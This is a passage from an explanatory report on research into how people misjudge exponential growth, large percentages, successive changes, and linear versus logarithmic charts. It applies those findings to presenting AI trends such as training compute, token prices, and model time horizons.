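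Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, measured the shortfall by fitting a line to the same data. The line related each person's estimate of the cases avoided to the difference between their estimates for fast and slow growth. If people had subtracted one estimate from the other, the slope would have been 1. Among people who answered the slowdown question first, it was 0.37 with growth rates and 0.14 with doubling times. Among people who had already estimated the cases under fast and slow growth, it was 0.69 with growth rates and 0.81 with doubling times. Schonger and Sele left out anyone who expected the measures to avoid more cases than would occur, which probably lowers the slopes somewhat, but they did this for both orders of questions.

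People judged a slowdown far more consistently after they had worked out the outcome of each growth path. Writers can work out these outcomes for readers. Instead of "Growth in training compute slows from 5x to 2.5x a year", they can write "In three years, the largest run would be 16 times today's size instead of 125 times."

Doubling times may also cause an error of their own when readers compare two rates. The best evidence comes from a study of cars, Larrick and Soll's *The MPG Illusion* (2008), which showed that people misjudge fuel savings when they see efficiency in miles per gallon. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 500 gallons. Replacing a car that does 25 with one that does 50 saves only 200 gallons, but it looks like the bigger improvement. People assume that fuel use falls in proportion as miles per gallon rise, so they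 undervalue improvements to the least efficient cars. They chose better when they saw gallons per 100 miles, because they could subtract one number from the other.

Doubling times work like miles per gallon. A driver divides the distance by the miles per gallon to find how much fuel a trip takes, and a forecaster divides a period by the doubling time to find how many doublings fit into it. A reader who assumes that every one-month cut in a doubling time has the same effect makes the same mistake as the car buyers, and compounding can make the error much larger than it is for fuel. This is an argument by analogy, because Larrick and Soll did not study growth.

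It also holds only when the period is fixed. Miles per gallon is a good measure for a driver who wants to know how far a full tank will go, because the driver can multiply by it. Similarly, a forecaster who wants a date multiplies the number of doublings by the doubling time. The time-gained question was so easy with doubling times because ten doublings that each take 5 days longer add 50 days.

The calculation works for AI too. A slowdown from 5x to 2.5x a year adds 3.9 months to each doubling. A 125-fold increase takes about seven doublings, so the slowdown delays a run that much larger by about 27 months. Giving both doubling times is a good way to show readers how long a slowdown would delay a run, but a poor way to show them how much smaller the runs in 2029 would be.

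### Warnings and intermediate steps

Telling people about the bias does not reliably remove it. At the end of the Swiss experiment, participants saw the question about fast growth again and said how they thought the others had answered it. Among those who had estimated cases, 83% of those shown growth rates and 91% of those shown doubling times thought most others had guessed too low. Most of them had also guessed too low. People who know that a mistake is common may still not know how large it is, and may think that only others make it.

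The evidence on whether teaching people about exponential growth reduces the bias is mixed. Schonger and Sele cite two studies in which teaching partly reduced it, including a field experiment on compound interest in China, and two in which it had almost no effect. In one of the studies that found almost no effect, Levy and Tasoff tried a simple graphical aid. Researchers have found the bias even among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

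*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) was one of the successes. The researchers first asked people to guess the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March 2020. The average guesses formed almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and people underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The researchers then tried to correct this misperception, including by having people work through intermediate steps before estimating the final number. People's estimates improved, and their support for social distancing increased.

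The pattern in the first study involves more than guessing too low. Someone who imagines a straight line between two points on an exponential curve overestimates everything in between. On a straight line from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest training run in March 2023 would have used about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released that month. A reader who thinks this way will believe past progress was steadier than it was and, if the trend continues, will expect too little from the next few years.

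Gavin Leech suggests giving a longer-period growth factor beside the yearly one. Writers could also show the intermediate steps, such as 5 times today's level after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three. They then wouldn't need to warn about a bias that most readers already know about.

### How far the results apply to AI

The evidence comparing growth rates with doubling times comes mainly from one experiment. Schonger and Sele's 2021 article uses data from their 2020 article, so it is not a replication. The participants' median age was 23, and 73% were women. Their most common fields of study were law, medicine and architecture. Schonger and Sele describe them as the kind of people who might one day hold elected office or sit as judges. That makes them a reasonable stand-in for educated readers without technical training, but not for the general public. They had also been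 hearing about exponential growth in the news for weeks, and people who had not might have done even worse.

The students were not allowed calculators, so they judged growth by intuition. Someone who sees an AI growth rate in a newspaper will probably do the same, but doubling times may have a much smaller advantage for a government analyst who can open a spreadsheet.

Under fast growth, disease cases in the experiment grew about 1,000-fold, which is close to the roughly 1,600-fold difference between Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for GPT-3 and Grok 4. But the cases took a month to grow that much, while training compute took five years. The experiment didn't test how people think about growth over several years, when readers might also doubt that the trend will last.

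The most serious limit is that Schonger and Sele did not test the measures that Epoch AI uses most. No group saw a yearly factor, such as "5x a year", or orders of magnitude. The growth-rate groups saw a small percentage that compounds 30 times. A three-year forecast of AI compute based on a yearly factor compounds only three times, and 5 × 5 × 5 is about as easy as seven doublings, so a yearly factor largely avoids the difficulty that made "26% per day" so misleading. The experiment is therefore good evidence that doubling times work better than small percentages for intuitive estimates of a future level, but it gives no reason to prefer doubling times to yearly factors. It also did not include percentages above 100, which people misread for other reasons.

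Schonger and Sele suggest that people convert growth rates into doubling times by the rule of 72, which means dividing 72 by the percentage, but this fails for AI. The rule works well for the disease, since 72 ÷ 9 gives 8 days and 72 ÷ 26 gives 2.8 days, close to the true 3. But it is an approximation for small percentages. For training compute, which grows 400% a year (5x), it gives a doubling time of 2.2 months, when the true figure is 5.2. A reader who trusted it would think that compute was growing about 45x a year.

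## How people read large percentages, multiples and falling prices

The students in Schonger and Sele's experiment on doubling times saw growth of 9% or 26% a day. Most AI growth rates are above 100% a year, and many people misread percentages that large, so they get even the first year's growth wrong, before any compounding.

### "125% more" and "125% of"

*The Off by 100% Bias* (Fisher and Mormann, 2022) reports six studies with 2,395 people, and eleven supplementary studies with 3,249, on how consumers understand claims about percentage increases. For example, a cordless vacuum cleaner with "125% longer runtime" than a competitor runs for 2.25 times as long. Many participants took the claim to mean 125% of the competitor's runtime, or 1.25 times as long. They forgot to add the increase to the original 100%, so their answers were 100 percentage points too low.

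Roughly half of consumers make this mistake, according to *Consumer Marketing Math*, a summary from the researchers' own business school, SMU Cox. In its example, a standard car headlight bulb lights 60 feet of road. A bulb with "130% more light" reaches 138 feet, but someone who makes the mistake expects 78 feet, which is 130% of 60.

Some people read growth of 110% as growth of 10%. If a $100,000 portfolio grows 90%, they correctly expect a gain of $90,000, but if it grows 110%, they expect a gain of only $10,000. They therefore think that growth of 110% is slower than growth of 90%. People who are good with numbers make this mistake too. Fisher and Mormann also tried paying participants, and Fisher concluded that laziness was not the whole explanation. He thinks people picture percentages as slices of a pie, which works for percentages below 100%.

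The same misreading would affect AI growth rates as follows, assuming that the reader then compounds correctly:

| Stated growth | True yearly factor | Misread as | True growth over three years | Misread growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110% a year | 2.1x | 1.1x | 9x | 1.3x |
| 150% a year | 2.5x | 1.5x | 16x | 3.4x |
| 230% a year | 3.3x | 2.3x | 36x | 12x |
| 400% a year | 5x | 4x | 125x | 64x |
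| 900% a year | 10x | 9x | 1,000x | 729x |

The error distorts estimates most when growth is just above 100%. Chip sales grow 150% a year, and a reader who takes that to mean 1.5x instead of 2.5x will make a three-year estimate that is too low by a factor of 4.6. For training compute, which grows 400% a year, the estimate is too low by a factor of two. The best-known examples from the research (110%, 125% and 130%) are all near the bottom of this range, so it is less certain that half of all readers would take "400% growth" to mean 4x. However, people made the same mistake about AI when they told Jaime Sevilla that "200% growth" meant a doubling.

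Fisher and Mormann found that fewer people made the error when the wording emphasised the difference between "more" and "of". Teaching the calculation is less dependable, as SMU Cox reports that people still struggle after learning it. A writer can give both forms, as in "sales were 2.5 times last year's, an increase of 150%", or only the multiple. For the multiple, "5 times as much" is clearer than "5 times more", which some readers will take to mean 5x and others 6x.

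### Why 500% can look bigger than 5x

A second line of research seems to point the other way. *Typical Ranges as Scale-Specific Benchmarks*, a paper in *Management Science*, argues that a large ratio looks larger as a percentage, such as 500%, than in an equivalent form such as "5 times". Increases, such as from 500% to 600%, also look larger as percentages. The proposed reason is that most percentages people see are between 0 and 100, so anything higher seems unusually large. The evidence comes from percentages in *New York Times* articles and a series of online experiments, some of which involved decisions with real stakes.

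According to the paper, the simpler explanation that 500 is a bigger number than 5 cannot account for all the results. The results fit better with theories in which people judge a number by comparing it with others they have seen, but those theories need extra assumptions.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different judgments. Fisher and Mormann's participants got a quantity wrong, such as how long a vacuum cleaner would run. The typical-range experiments are about how large a ratio seems. Someone who reads that computing capacity grew 150% could calculate that 100 units became 150 instead of 250, and still think 150% is an enormous rate.

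Such a reader's reaction is harder to predict, because the miscalculation should weaken it and the impression should strengthen it. *Typical Ranges as Scale-Specific Benchmarks* does not cite Fisher and Mormann, so it doesn't help here. The arithmetic suggests the miscalculation matters most just above 100%, where it removes almost half of the true value, and the impression matters more at several hundred per cent, where a missing 100 points makes less difference.

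The typical-range effect makes it easy to exaggerate an acceleration. Suppose growth in training compute rose from 5x to 6x a year. In percentages, growth rises from 400% to 500%, which the paper's findings suggest will look larger. The doubling time falls from 5.2 months to 4.6, which looks minor.

People also stop noticing how much very large totals differ. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues report four experiments on the cost of government programmes. Non-experts told the costs apart better when the researchers converted them into smaller numbers, even in unfamiliar units. The same method could help people compare FLOP counts in AI, though the experiments were about money, not computation. If GPT-3's training run counts as 1, GPT-4's is about 68 and Grok 4's about 1,600. Readers can compare these numbers without knowing what a FLOP is.

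### Adding up successive years

People also make mistakes when they combine one year's percentage change with the next. Chen and Rao (2007), in *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, showed 255 marketing students two successive changes in a quantity such as fuel efficiency or the price of petrol, and asked for the overall change. A 30% increase followed by a 25% increase is a 62.5% increase overall, rather than 55%, because the second increase applies to a larger base. Across the study, 59% of the students added the percentages and 26% chose the correct answer.

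People who add successive percentage changes leave out the product of the two changes, the same *ab* term that makes percentages awkward for combining AI trends. That product is 7.5 points in Chen and Rao's example, but at AI growth rates it is most of the total increase. Adding two years of 400% annual growth gives 800%, or 9x, but the true result is 25x. Over three years, adding gives 13x, while the true result is 125x. Adding in this way corresponds to the straight line in Levy and Tasoff's model of exponential growth bias.

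Chen and Rao then tested ways to reduce the error, using pairs of discounts on a textbook. Offering $2 for the right answer cut the share who added the two discounts together from 44% to 26%. Easier numbers helped about as much. When the discounts were 55% and 15%, 38% of students added them and 43% answered correctly, but when they were 50% and 20%, 19% added them and 79% answered correctly. Some people evidently know the rule but don't think the calculation is worth doing. This is a reason to round AI growth rates to numbers that readers can multiply in their heads.

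A third test, with only 46 students, is the most relevant to AI prices. When the price of petrol rose by 70% and then by 45%, half the students added the two percentages. When it fell by the same percentages, only 18% did, presumably because a price cannot fall by 115%. Increases have no such limit, so someone who adds up three years of growth in training compute gets 1,200%, which looks possible. Two successive price falls of 90% add up to 180%, which is impossible, so a reader may notice the mistake and work out that the real fall is 99%.

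The error also affected what people bought in a small kitchen shop in Florida. Chen and Rao had the shop sell cutting boards at 40% off in some weeks and at 20% off plus "an extra 25%" off in others. The final price was the same, but the double discount brought in more buyers, revenue and profit. They call the result tentative because it comes from a single shop over eight weeks.

People also get confused when a percentage rise follows a fall. Newall (2016), in *Downside financial risk is misunderstood*, ran five experiments with 3,498 participants and found that many believed equal percentage gains and losses cancel out. In fact, recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain. Participants often made the mistake even when the gain and loss were both 100%, where the loss leaves nothing, and even when they could earn money by answering correctly. In AI, the price per unit of use can fall while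 the amount of use rises, so a reader may have to combine a large fall with a much larger rise.

### Presenting growth as a fall

An example in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* helps explain why people continue falling series more accurately than rising ones. An index goes from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. Five years later it reaches 22,026, which is hard to believe. The same series in reverse starts at 22,026, falls to 403 in five years and reaches 3 five years after that. Few people would find that surprising.

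In the number experiment, 35 students worked through 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Among those who predicted a future value, the median β (where 1 means no bias) was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with about 0.2 for rising series in 1975. If a price falls by a factor of three every year, someone with a β of 0.2 expects it to fall by a factor of only 1.25 a year, and someone with a β of 0.6 expects a factor of 1.9. The error was therefore much smaller with falling series, though still present, but this compares two separate experiments, and Hamann criticises the design of the earlier one. Students who were asked for the year in which a series would reach a given level did better still, as the Swiss students did when asked for dates.

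Timmers and Wagenaar's explanation is that most of the fall happens within the first few numbers of a falling series, and that answers can't go below zero, which limits how far wrong they can be. Their later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, repeats their suggestion that people estimate growth from a few early differences between the numbers. In a falling series, those differences are the largest.

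This is a good argument for quoting prices. Timmers and Wagenaar mention the litres of petrol that a dollar buys as an inverse measure of rising petrol prices. With AI, the everyday measure is the price per unit of use, which already falls as the amount that a dollar buys rises. But their participants saw actual values, such as 1,097 and then 403, rather than percentage falls, which are much harder to read.

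### Percentage falls in AI prices

Developers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives a widely quoted example of how far prices have fallen. In November 2022, a model that matched GPT-3.5's score on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, a model at that level cost $0.07.

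The price had fallen 286-fold, or by 99.65%, over 23 months. That is a factor of about 19 a year, equivalent to halving every 2.8 months. A dollar bought about 14 million tokens, up from 50,000. Rounding the period to a year and a half would give a factor of 43 a year, so the exact dates matter when a price falls this fast.

Of all these forms, the percentage is the least informative, because every large fall is close to 100%:

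| Price divided by | Percentage fall | New cost of work that used to cost $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | $10.00 |
| 50 | 98% | $2.00 |
| 200 | 99.5% | $0.50 |
| 286 | 99.65% | $0.35 |

A 99.5% fall leaves a price at a quarter of what a 98% fall would leave, although it sounds only slightly better. Rounding makes this worse, because "99%" to the nearest whole number covers everything from a 67-fold fall to a 200-fold one. Percentages nearly hide the differences between fast falls, whereas they exaggerate the differences between fast rises if the typical-range findings apply.

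A percentage is a good measure of how much a company saves on a fixed amount of work. If the work costs $100, a tenfold fall in price saves $90 and a fiftyfold fall saves $98, only $8 more. For a company with a fixed budget, the factor is the right measure, because the larger fall lets it buy five times as much work as the smaller one. Much of the interest in AI prices is in what people will do with AI once it is cheap, which depends on how much more they can buy.

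A short series of prices avoids the percentage. If a price falls by a factor of 19 each year, $20 becomes about $1 after one year and about 5 cents after two. Timmers and Wagenaar's results suggest that people will follow such a series fairly well, although the steepest fall they tested was a factor of three a year.

The average rate hides uneven progress, as it does for chip performance per dollar. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the earlier price. Between then and October 2024, prices fell to $0.07, or by a factor of about 8 a year, less than half the rate for the whole period.

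### Which price is falling

The GPT-3.5 example tracks the price of a token at a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI did the same for many levels of ability in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), where "inference" means running a model after its training. Depending on the test and the score, the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The median was 50, or 200 counting only data from after January 2024. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. In percentages, that range is 89% to 99.9% a year, so a newspaper could accurately report "falls of around 90% or more" and still hide the hundredfold difference between the slowest and fastest falls.

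A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so they can cost less per token but more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the cost of running a whole test. It finds that the price of a given score fell 5–10x a year, far less than Epoch AI's median. Differences in data and time period probably explain part of the gap, so the gap doesn't isolate the cost of the extra tokens.

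They also tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, which limits the effect of competition on prices, and then removing the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3x a year. Hardware alone improves more slowly. Epoch AI's figure is that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, which means the price of the same performance falls 33% a year.

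| What becomes cheaper | Factor a year | Percentage fall a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | 1.49x | 33% | 21 months |
| A given test score, from better algorithms alone | 3x | 67% | 7.6 months |
| Running a whole test at a given score | 5–10x | 80–90% | 3.6–5.2 months |
| A token at a given score (median) | 50x | 98% | 2.1 months |

The yearly factors in the top and bottom rows differ more than thirtyfold. A reader who misreads any one of the figures is unlikely to be off by that much.

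None of these rows gives the cost of using the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on difficult tests has depended on more expensive models. A customer who always moves to the newest model does not benefit from the falling price of GPT-3.5-level ability, because they no longer buy it. Suppose the new model's price per token is 90% lower than the old one's, but it uses 900% more tokens on each task. The two changes cancel, so the task costs the same as before. Newall's participants, who expected equal percentages to cancel, would probably conclude that the cost had soared. If the new model used 20 times as many tokens, the task would cost twice as much, despite the lower price per token.

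## Experiments with linear and logarithmic graphs

People often see AI growth as a line on a chart, and whoever draws it has to choose a linear or a logarithmic vertical axis. Newspapers and governments faced the same choice with COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, and several research groups tested which axis the public understood better. One group concluded that the media should use linear axes, another preferred logarithmic ones, and a third found that the axis made no difference. The groups disagreed mostly because they asked people to do different things.

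### Two experiments from April 2020

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. About half saw a linear axis and the rest a logarithmic one. One question was whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. The published regression results imply that about 84% of the linear group correctly chose the later period, against 41% of the logarithmic group. With a second graph, of a made-up infection, the figures were 92% and 10%.

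Ten per cent is much worse than guessing, so people must have misread the logarithmic graph in a consistent way. They probably took a flatter stretch of line to mean a smaller increase. On a logarithmic axis, it means a smaller growth factor, but the number of deaths added can still be larger because the total is already larger. Their answer about the COVID-19 graph would have been right if the question had been about percentage growth.

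Participants also predicted the total for 25 April, a week ahead. The total was 39,014 on 18 April and reached 54,256 on the 25th. Romano and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within the 95% interval of a statistical forecast, roughly 49,200 to 62,600. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group were accurate. The logarithmic group's predictions were higher than the linear group's.

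This is weaker evidence against logarithmic axes than it looks, because by then US deaths were no longer growing by a constant factor. The statistical model behind the forecast adds the same number of deaths every day, and its central forecast of 55,791 was close to the actual number. Someone reading the linear graph would therefore have predicted about the right number by extending the end of the curve in a straight line, while someone who extended the logarithmic curve without allowing for its bend would have predicted too many deaths.

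When growth was closer to exponential, people made better estimates with a logarithmic axis. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) recruited 122 volunteers through social media and explained logarithmic scales to them. The volunteers then saw graphs of the first 20 days of hypothetical outbreaks and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Average growth ranged from 31% to 38% a day. For the two slowest outbreaks, people underestimated less with a logarithmic axis, and at 31% their estimates were close to correct.

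For the three faster outbreaks, the range of the axis mattered more. People did worst with a linear axis that ran to 10,000 cases, so far above the data that the curve stayed near the bottom of the graph. With a linear axis that ended at 1,000 cases, they generally did about as well as with a logarithmic one. The range of the logarithmic axis made no difference.

In both experiments, people predicted better on the axis that made the future curve closer to a straight line. This is the logarithmic axis when growth is steadily exponential, and the linear axis when growth slows until each day adds about the same number. The comparison is imperfect because newspaper readers do not get the briefing on logarithmic scales that the volunteers had.

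### Effects on opinions

*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) tested opinions instead of comprehension, in a survey of 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020 with quotas for age, gender, language and province. One group saw a linear graph of Canadian COVID-19 cases, another saw a logarithmic graph, and a third saw no graph. Everyone then rated their support for the instruction to stay at home and said when they expected the government to let nearly everyone return to work. The three groups gave almost the same answers.

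A graph could not increase support much, since 54% of respondents gave the maximum score of 10. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or had already seen many graphs of both kinds. These explanations may not apply to AI, because fewer people have firm opinions about it. The result also doesn't show whether people understood the graphs.

Romano and colleagues did report effects on opinions. People shown the linear graph were more worried about the health crisis than those shown the logarithmic one, and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer. But they also supported the closures less strongly and expected to wear masks less often, so they were not consistently more or less cautious.

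But these differences depend on statistical adjustments. A simple comparison of the two groups shows no clear effect on any of the four policy questions, and the difference in worry is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The adjustments control for, among other things, whether people answered the comprehension questions correctly, which the axis strongly affected. Controlling for correct answers undoes much of the benefit of assigning people at random, because it compares typical members of the linear group with the unusual tenth of the logarithmic group who understood the second graph.

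Without those adjustments, the two experiments had mostly similar results on policy. There is strong evidence that the axis affects what people understand, but little that it affects which policies they support.

### Reading a value and predicting a path

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suggested that earlier results conflicted because each axis suits a different task. They tested this on 95 students in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science. Each student saw made-up daily COVID-19 cases for three countries, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Spain had a large outbreak, the Czech Republic had a similar outbreak that started later, and Finland had a small one.

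| Question | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The first three questions were about data already on the graph, and the common mistakes came from reading the logarithmic axis as if it were linear. On day 6, Spain's point was halfway between the lines for 100 and 1,000, which is about 316 on a logarithmic axis. The right option was 300, but many students chose 500. On the second question, 52% of the logarithmic group thought Spain's cases had increased equally in both periods, because the line had risen by equal distances.

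The fourth question, about the future, had only two possible answers, so the linear group's score of 60% was little better than guessing. The Czech curve was still low on the linear axis and looked like Finland's, but on the logarithmic axis its slope matched Spain's, which students could see without reading any numbers.

The last question, which required both skills, asked students to estimate the number of Czech cases on day 10. The correct answer was 640. With the linear axis, the language students guessed 282 on average and the computer science students 414. The logarithmic group guessed too high, averaging roughly 1,100 judging by the reported difference of about 756 cases between the linear and logarithmic groups. The linear group was too low by a factor of 1.8 and the logarithmic group too high by a factor of 1.7, so the errors were proportionally about the same size.

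A logarithmic axis therefore helps people see where a line is going, but they can still misread the value at that point. A student who found the right position for 640 but read the axis as linear would have answered about 825, which explains only part of the overestimate.

The difference between reading a graph and predicting from it explains much of the earlier disagreement. People in the US experiment did badly with the logarithmic axis mainly when they had to describe past increases. Hutzler's volunteers had to predict, and they did better with it. The Vilnius experiment had fewer than 50 students for each axis, so a figure such as 42% could easily be off by 14 percentage points, but the differences between the axes are much too large to be due to chance.

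The fourth question was also easier than most forecasts because the students could use Spain's outbreak, which was further along, as a guide, and AI forecasters have no comparable example. The result applies more directly to comparisons between AI developers. If one company's training runs are smaller than another's but are growing by the same factor, the two lines are parallel on a logarithmic axis, while on a linear axis the smaller company's runs may hardly seem to be growing.

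### What a short lesson changed

The students then saw two explanatory slides and answered the same questions again, using graphs with more labels and gridlines. The logarithmic group was told that each main label was ten times the one before. The linear group was told that outbreaks can differ in size and timing, and was encouraged to compare the three curves.

| Axis and question | Language students | Computer science students |
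|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: cases on day 6 | 50% to 58% correct | 35% to 89% correct |
| Logarithmic: period of larger increase | 42% to 73% correct | 42% to 96% correct |
| Logarithmic: change in the gap | 50% to 54% correct | 58% to 89% correct |
| Linear: average guess for day 10 (correct answer 640) | 282 to 406 | 414 to 615 |

On the linear axis, the share of students who correctly matched the Czech Republic with Spain rose from 61% to 93%, with similar gains in both groups.

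Before the lesson, the computer science students were more confident than the language students but no more accurate. They also learned much more from the lesson. The language students are more like a general audience, and 42% of them still misread a simple value after the lesson. A note on how to read a logarithmic axis is worth including, but it will not help everyone.

Even these gains may not all come from the lesson. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without the lesson. They also told students that they could change their answers, which may have prompted some to look more carefully. The new labels also made the graphs easier to read.

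### Scientists and scattered data

Scientific training does not reliably prevent these mistakes. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of members of the Ecological Society of America that received 988 responses. On the overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted graphs correctly with linear axes and 56% with logarithmic ones. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%.

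Both axes of those graphs were logarithmic, which makes them harder to read than a typical AI chart, where only the vertical axis is. Duncan Menge explains in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* (2018), his account of the project, that the team left out graphs with a single logarithmic axis to keep the survey manageable. The exact percentages therefore do not apply to AI charts. His other findings are more useful to someone preparing a chart for government scientists or analysts. Respondents' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them, and the team found no differences by age, gender or career stage.

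The points on charts of AI data are usually scattered around the trend, which raises another difficulty. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, some by pointing to where the trend would go and others by giving a number. People extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones, even when they answered by pointing, so difficulty with large numbers doesn't fully explain the error.

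One explanation is that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one, in which each increase is larger than the last by a fixed amount. The numbers 1, 2, 4 continue as 8, 16, 32 if they are doubling, but as 7, 11, 16 if they are quadratic. The first few points of the two curves look similar, especially with noise, and the error becomes large only later.

A logarithmic axis reduced the underestimation, and people who knew more mathematics also underestimated less. Replacing the scattered points with a smooth curve also reduced it, so an AI chart should include a fitted line as well as the individual models. However, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues reported that participants who saw a smooth exponential curve on a logarithmic axis tended to overestimate it.

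### Tables, confidence and behaviour

People may forecast better without a graph. *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) compared line graphs with tables in three experiments. Participants saw five weekly totals of US cases and forecast the totals three, six and nine days ahead.

In late March 2020, people who saw a table expected an average of 281,000 cases after nine days, and those who saw a graph expected 263,000. The true number was 341,000. By April growth had slowed, and both groups guessed too high, with averages of 718,000 for the table and 807,000 for the graph, compared with a true number of 678,000. The table group was also closer in a third experiment, which used the same data for a hypothetical country. In the first two experiments, people who saw a graph were more confident in their forecasts, even though they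 were less accurate.

These results cover only participants who understood the task. In the first experiment, Fansher and colleagues excluded 400 of the 1,198 participants for giving impossible forecasts, such as a fall in the cumulative number of cases. A chart of cumulative totals in AI, such as the world's stock of computing capacity, could easily cause the same confusion.

Fansher's team also checked whether people with higher forecasts behaved differently. Those who expected more cases thought social distancing would have to last longer, but the correlations were weak (0.15 in March and 0.10 in April). In March they were also slightly more likely to report keeping their distance, but that relationship had disappeared by April. People's forecasts had little connection with their behaviour even for a disease they might catch themselves, so a clearer AI chart may not change many readers'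 behaviour either.

### Choosing the axis for an AI chart

None of these experiments used AI data. The participants had followed the pandemic for weeks and had strong reasons to care about it, while many readers of an AI chart know little about the subject. Readers would probably also have trouble with logarithmic axes on AI charts, because people in the US experiment made even more mistakes with the made-up infection than with COVID-19. The results on prediction are less certain to apply, because they concern growth over days and AI forecasts cover years.

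An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Suppose that the longest time horizon of any model doubles every six months and has reached 16 hours. On a linear chart 10 centimetres tall, with the newest model at the top, the leading model from six months earlier is halfway up. The leading model from two years earlier is 6 millimetres from the bottom, and the one from four years earlier is less than half a millimetre from it. A viewer sees years of almost no growth followed by a sudden leap.

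On a logarithmic chart of the same height, running from 1 minute to 1,000 minutes, every doubling takes up 1 centimetre. Progress looks steady and unremarkable, and the last six months look like any other six months.

The linear chart correctly shows that the latest gains are the largest in hours. The time horizon rose by 12 hours in the last year, after reaching only 4 hours in all the years before. But the chart also gives the false impression that something special has just happened, because an exponential curve on a linear axis always seems to take off near the right-hand edge. If the trend lasted two more years, the time horizon would be 256 hours, and on a new linear chart today's model would be only 6 millimetres above the bottom.

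The logarithmic chart correctly shows that the growth rate has not changed, and a real acceleration or slowdown would appear as a bend in the line. But it plots 16 hours only slightly above 8, which makes the newest model look barely better than its predecessor.

Readers make opposite mistakes with linear and logarithmic charts, so a writer with enough space should show both. Each title should state what to look for, such as "Length of task in hours" for the linear chart and "Rate of growth" for the logarithmic one. None of these experiments tested the two charts side by side, so this advice is based on the errors people made with each one separately. Some readers may think the charts show different data, so a caption should state that the data are the same.

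A writer with space for only one chart should choose its axis according to the chart's purpose. A linear axis is better for showing how much has changed so far, and it should end just above the latest data point. If it extended to a forecast of 256 hours, today's 16 hours would be almost invisible, like the curves that Hutzler's volunteers saw on an axis running to 10,000. A logarithmic axis is better for showing a forecast or comparing growth rates.

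### Labels and future dates

Labels on a logarithmic axis should give actual values. Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, warns against labelling an axis with the logarithms themselves, because a reader who misses the word "log" in the title will misread the scale. For a general audience, ordinary numbers are also safer than powers of ten. A referee for an early version of the ecologists' paper misread distances of 1 to 100 metres as 10 to 10¹⁰⁰ metres, which contributed to the journal rejecting it.

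Graphs of time horizons can have labels in familiar units, such as 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Each is about four times the last, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and writers can add a short note that each line means tasks four times as long. Closer labels also reduce the error when someone reads the axis as linear. Halfway between 100 and 1,000 minutes on a logarithmic axis is 316 minutes, but a linear reading gives 550, 74% too high. Halfway between 4 and 16 hours is 8 hours, and a linear reading gives 10, 25% too high. Printing the values beside the most important models saves readers from estimating them.

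The Vilnius students could not accurately predict the number for day 10 with either axis, so a forecaster should extend the trend as a dashed line and print the value at a marked date. In the time-horizon example, the label two years ahead could be "256 hours if the trend continues". A small table with the values for today (16 hours), next year (64) and the year after (256) would also help, because people forecast better from tables than from graphs.

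A single dashed line can make a forecast look more certain than it is, especially on a logarithmic axis, where the line continues straight. The US participants who saw the logarithmic axis predicted too many deaths just as growth was slowing. A similar error could be large in AI. Growth in chip sales fell from roughly 6x a year to 2.5x, so extending the earlier trend for two years would have predicted a 36-fold increase instead of a sixfold one. A second dashed line would show that growth might slow. For example, if the time horizon doubled once a year instead of twice, it would reach 64 hours in two years instead of 256.

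## What AI capability scores allow one to say about growth

The claims one can make about growth in an AI capability score depend on what zero means on its scale and whether the scale has a maximum. A time horizon can double from 8 hours to 16, just as a training run can double in size. Doubling a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no useful meaning because the scale's zero is arbitrary, and a test score of 60% cannot double because the maximum is 100%.

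### Ratio, interval and bounded scales

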